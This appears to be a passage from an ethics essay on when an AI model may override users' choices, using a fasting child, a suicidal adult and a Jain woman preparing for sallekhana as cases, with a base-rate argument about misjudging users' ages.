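There is a good case for treating children differently, since other people owe them certain functionings and not just the chance to achieve them. If a thirteen-year-old asks for help with a fast of several weeks, an assistant should decline, say plainly that the fast is dangerous, and urge her to talk to a doctor or another adult she trusts. Respect for her religion doesn't require the assistant to do more, and it would be a poor reason to help her starve. If she only wants to skip lunch on a holy day, the assistant can help her plan a good breakfast.

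A suicidal adult is in some ways like the man on the wrong train. He may be acting against values he has held for years, and death would remove every option he has. One of London and Heidari's conditions for overriding someone is knowing what he would choose if he were calmer, and an assistant often can't know this. But it can direct him to people who can help and refuse to describe methods. These steps may save his life, and they do him little harm if the assistant has misread him.

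A cautious assistant will sometimes misinterpret religious users. If an old, terminally ill Jain woman asks how to prepare for *sallekhana*, a system with little information about her faith may treat her as suicidal. The assistant could reasonably ask whether anyone is pressuring her and whether she has spoken to her doctor, but answering everything she says with a crisis line number would be insulting.

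Age is also hard to judge from a conversation. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about fasting and 50 of them are under eighteen. A system that identifies 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors will flag 45 minors and about 48 adults, so more than half the people it treats as children will be adults. This is a reason for the system to give safety advice to everyone it flags, and to let adults show their age before it withholds anything from them.
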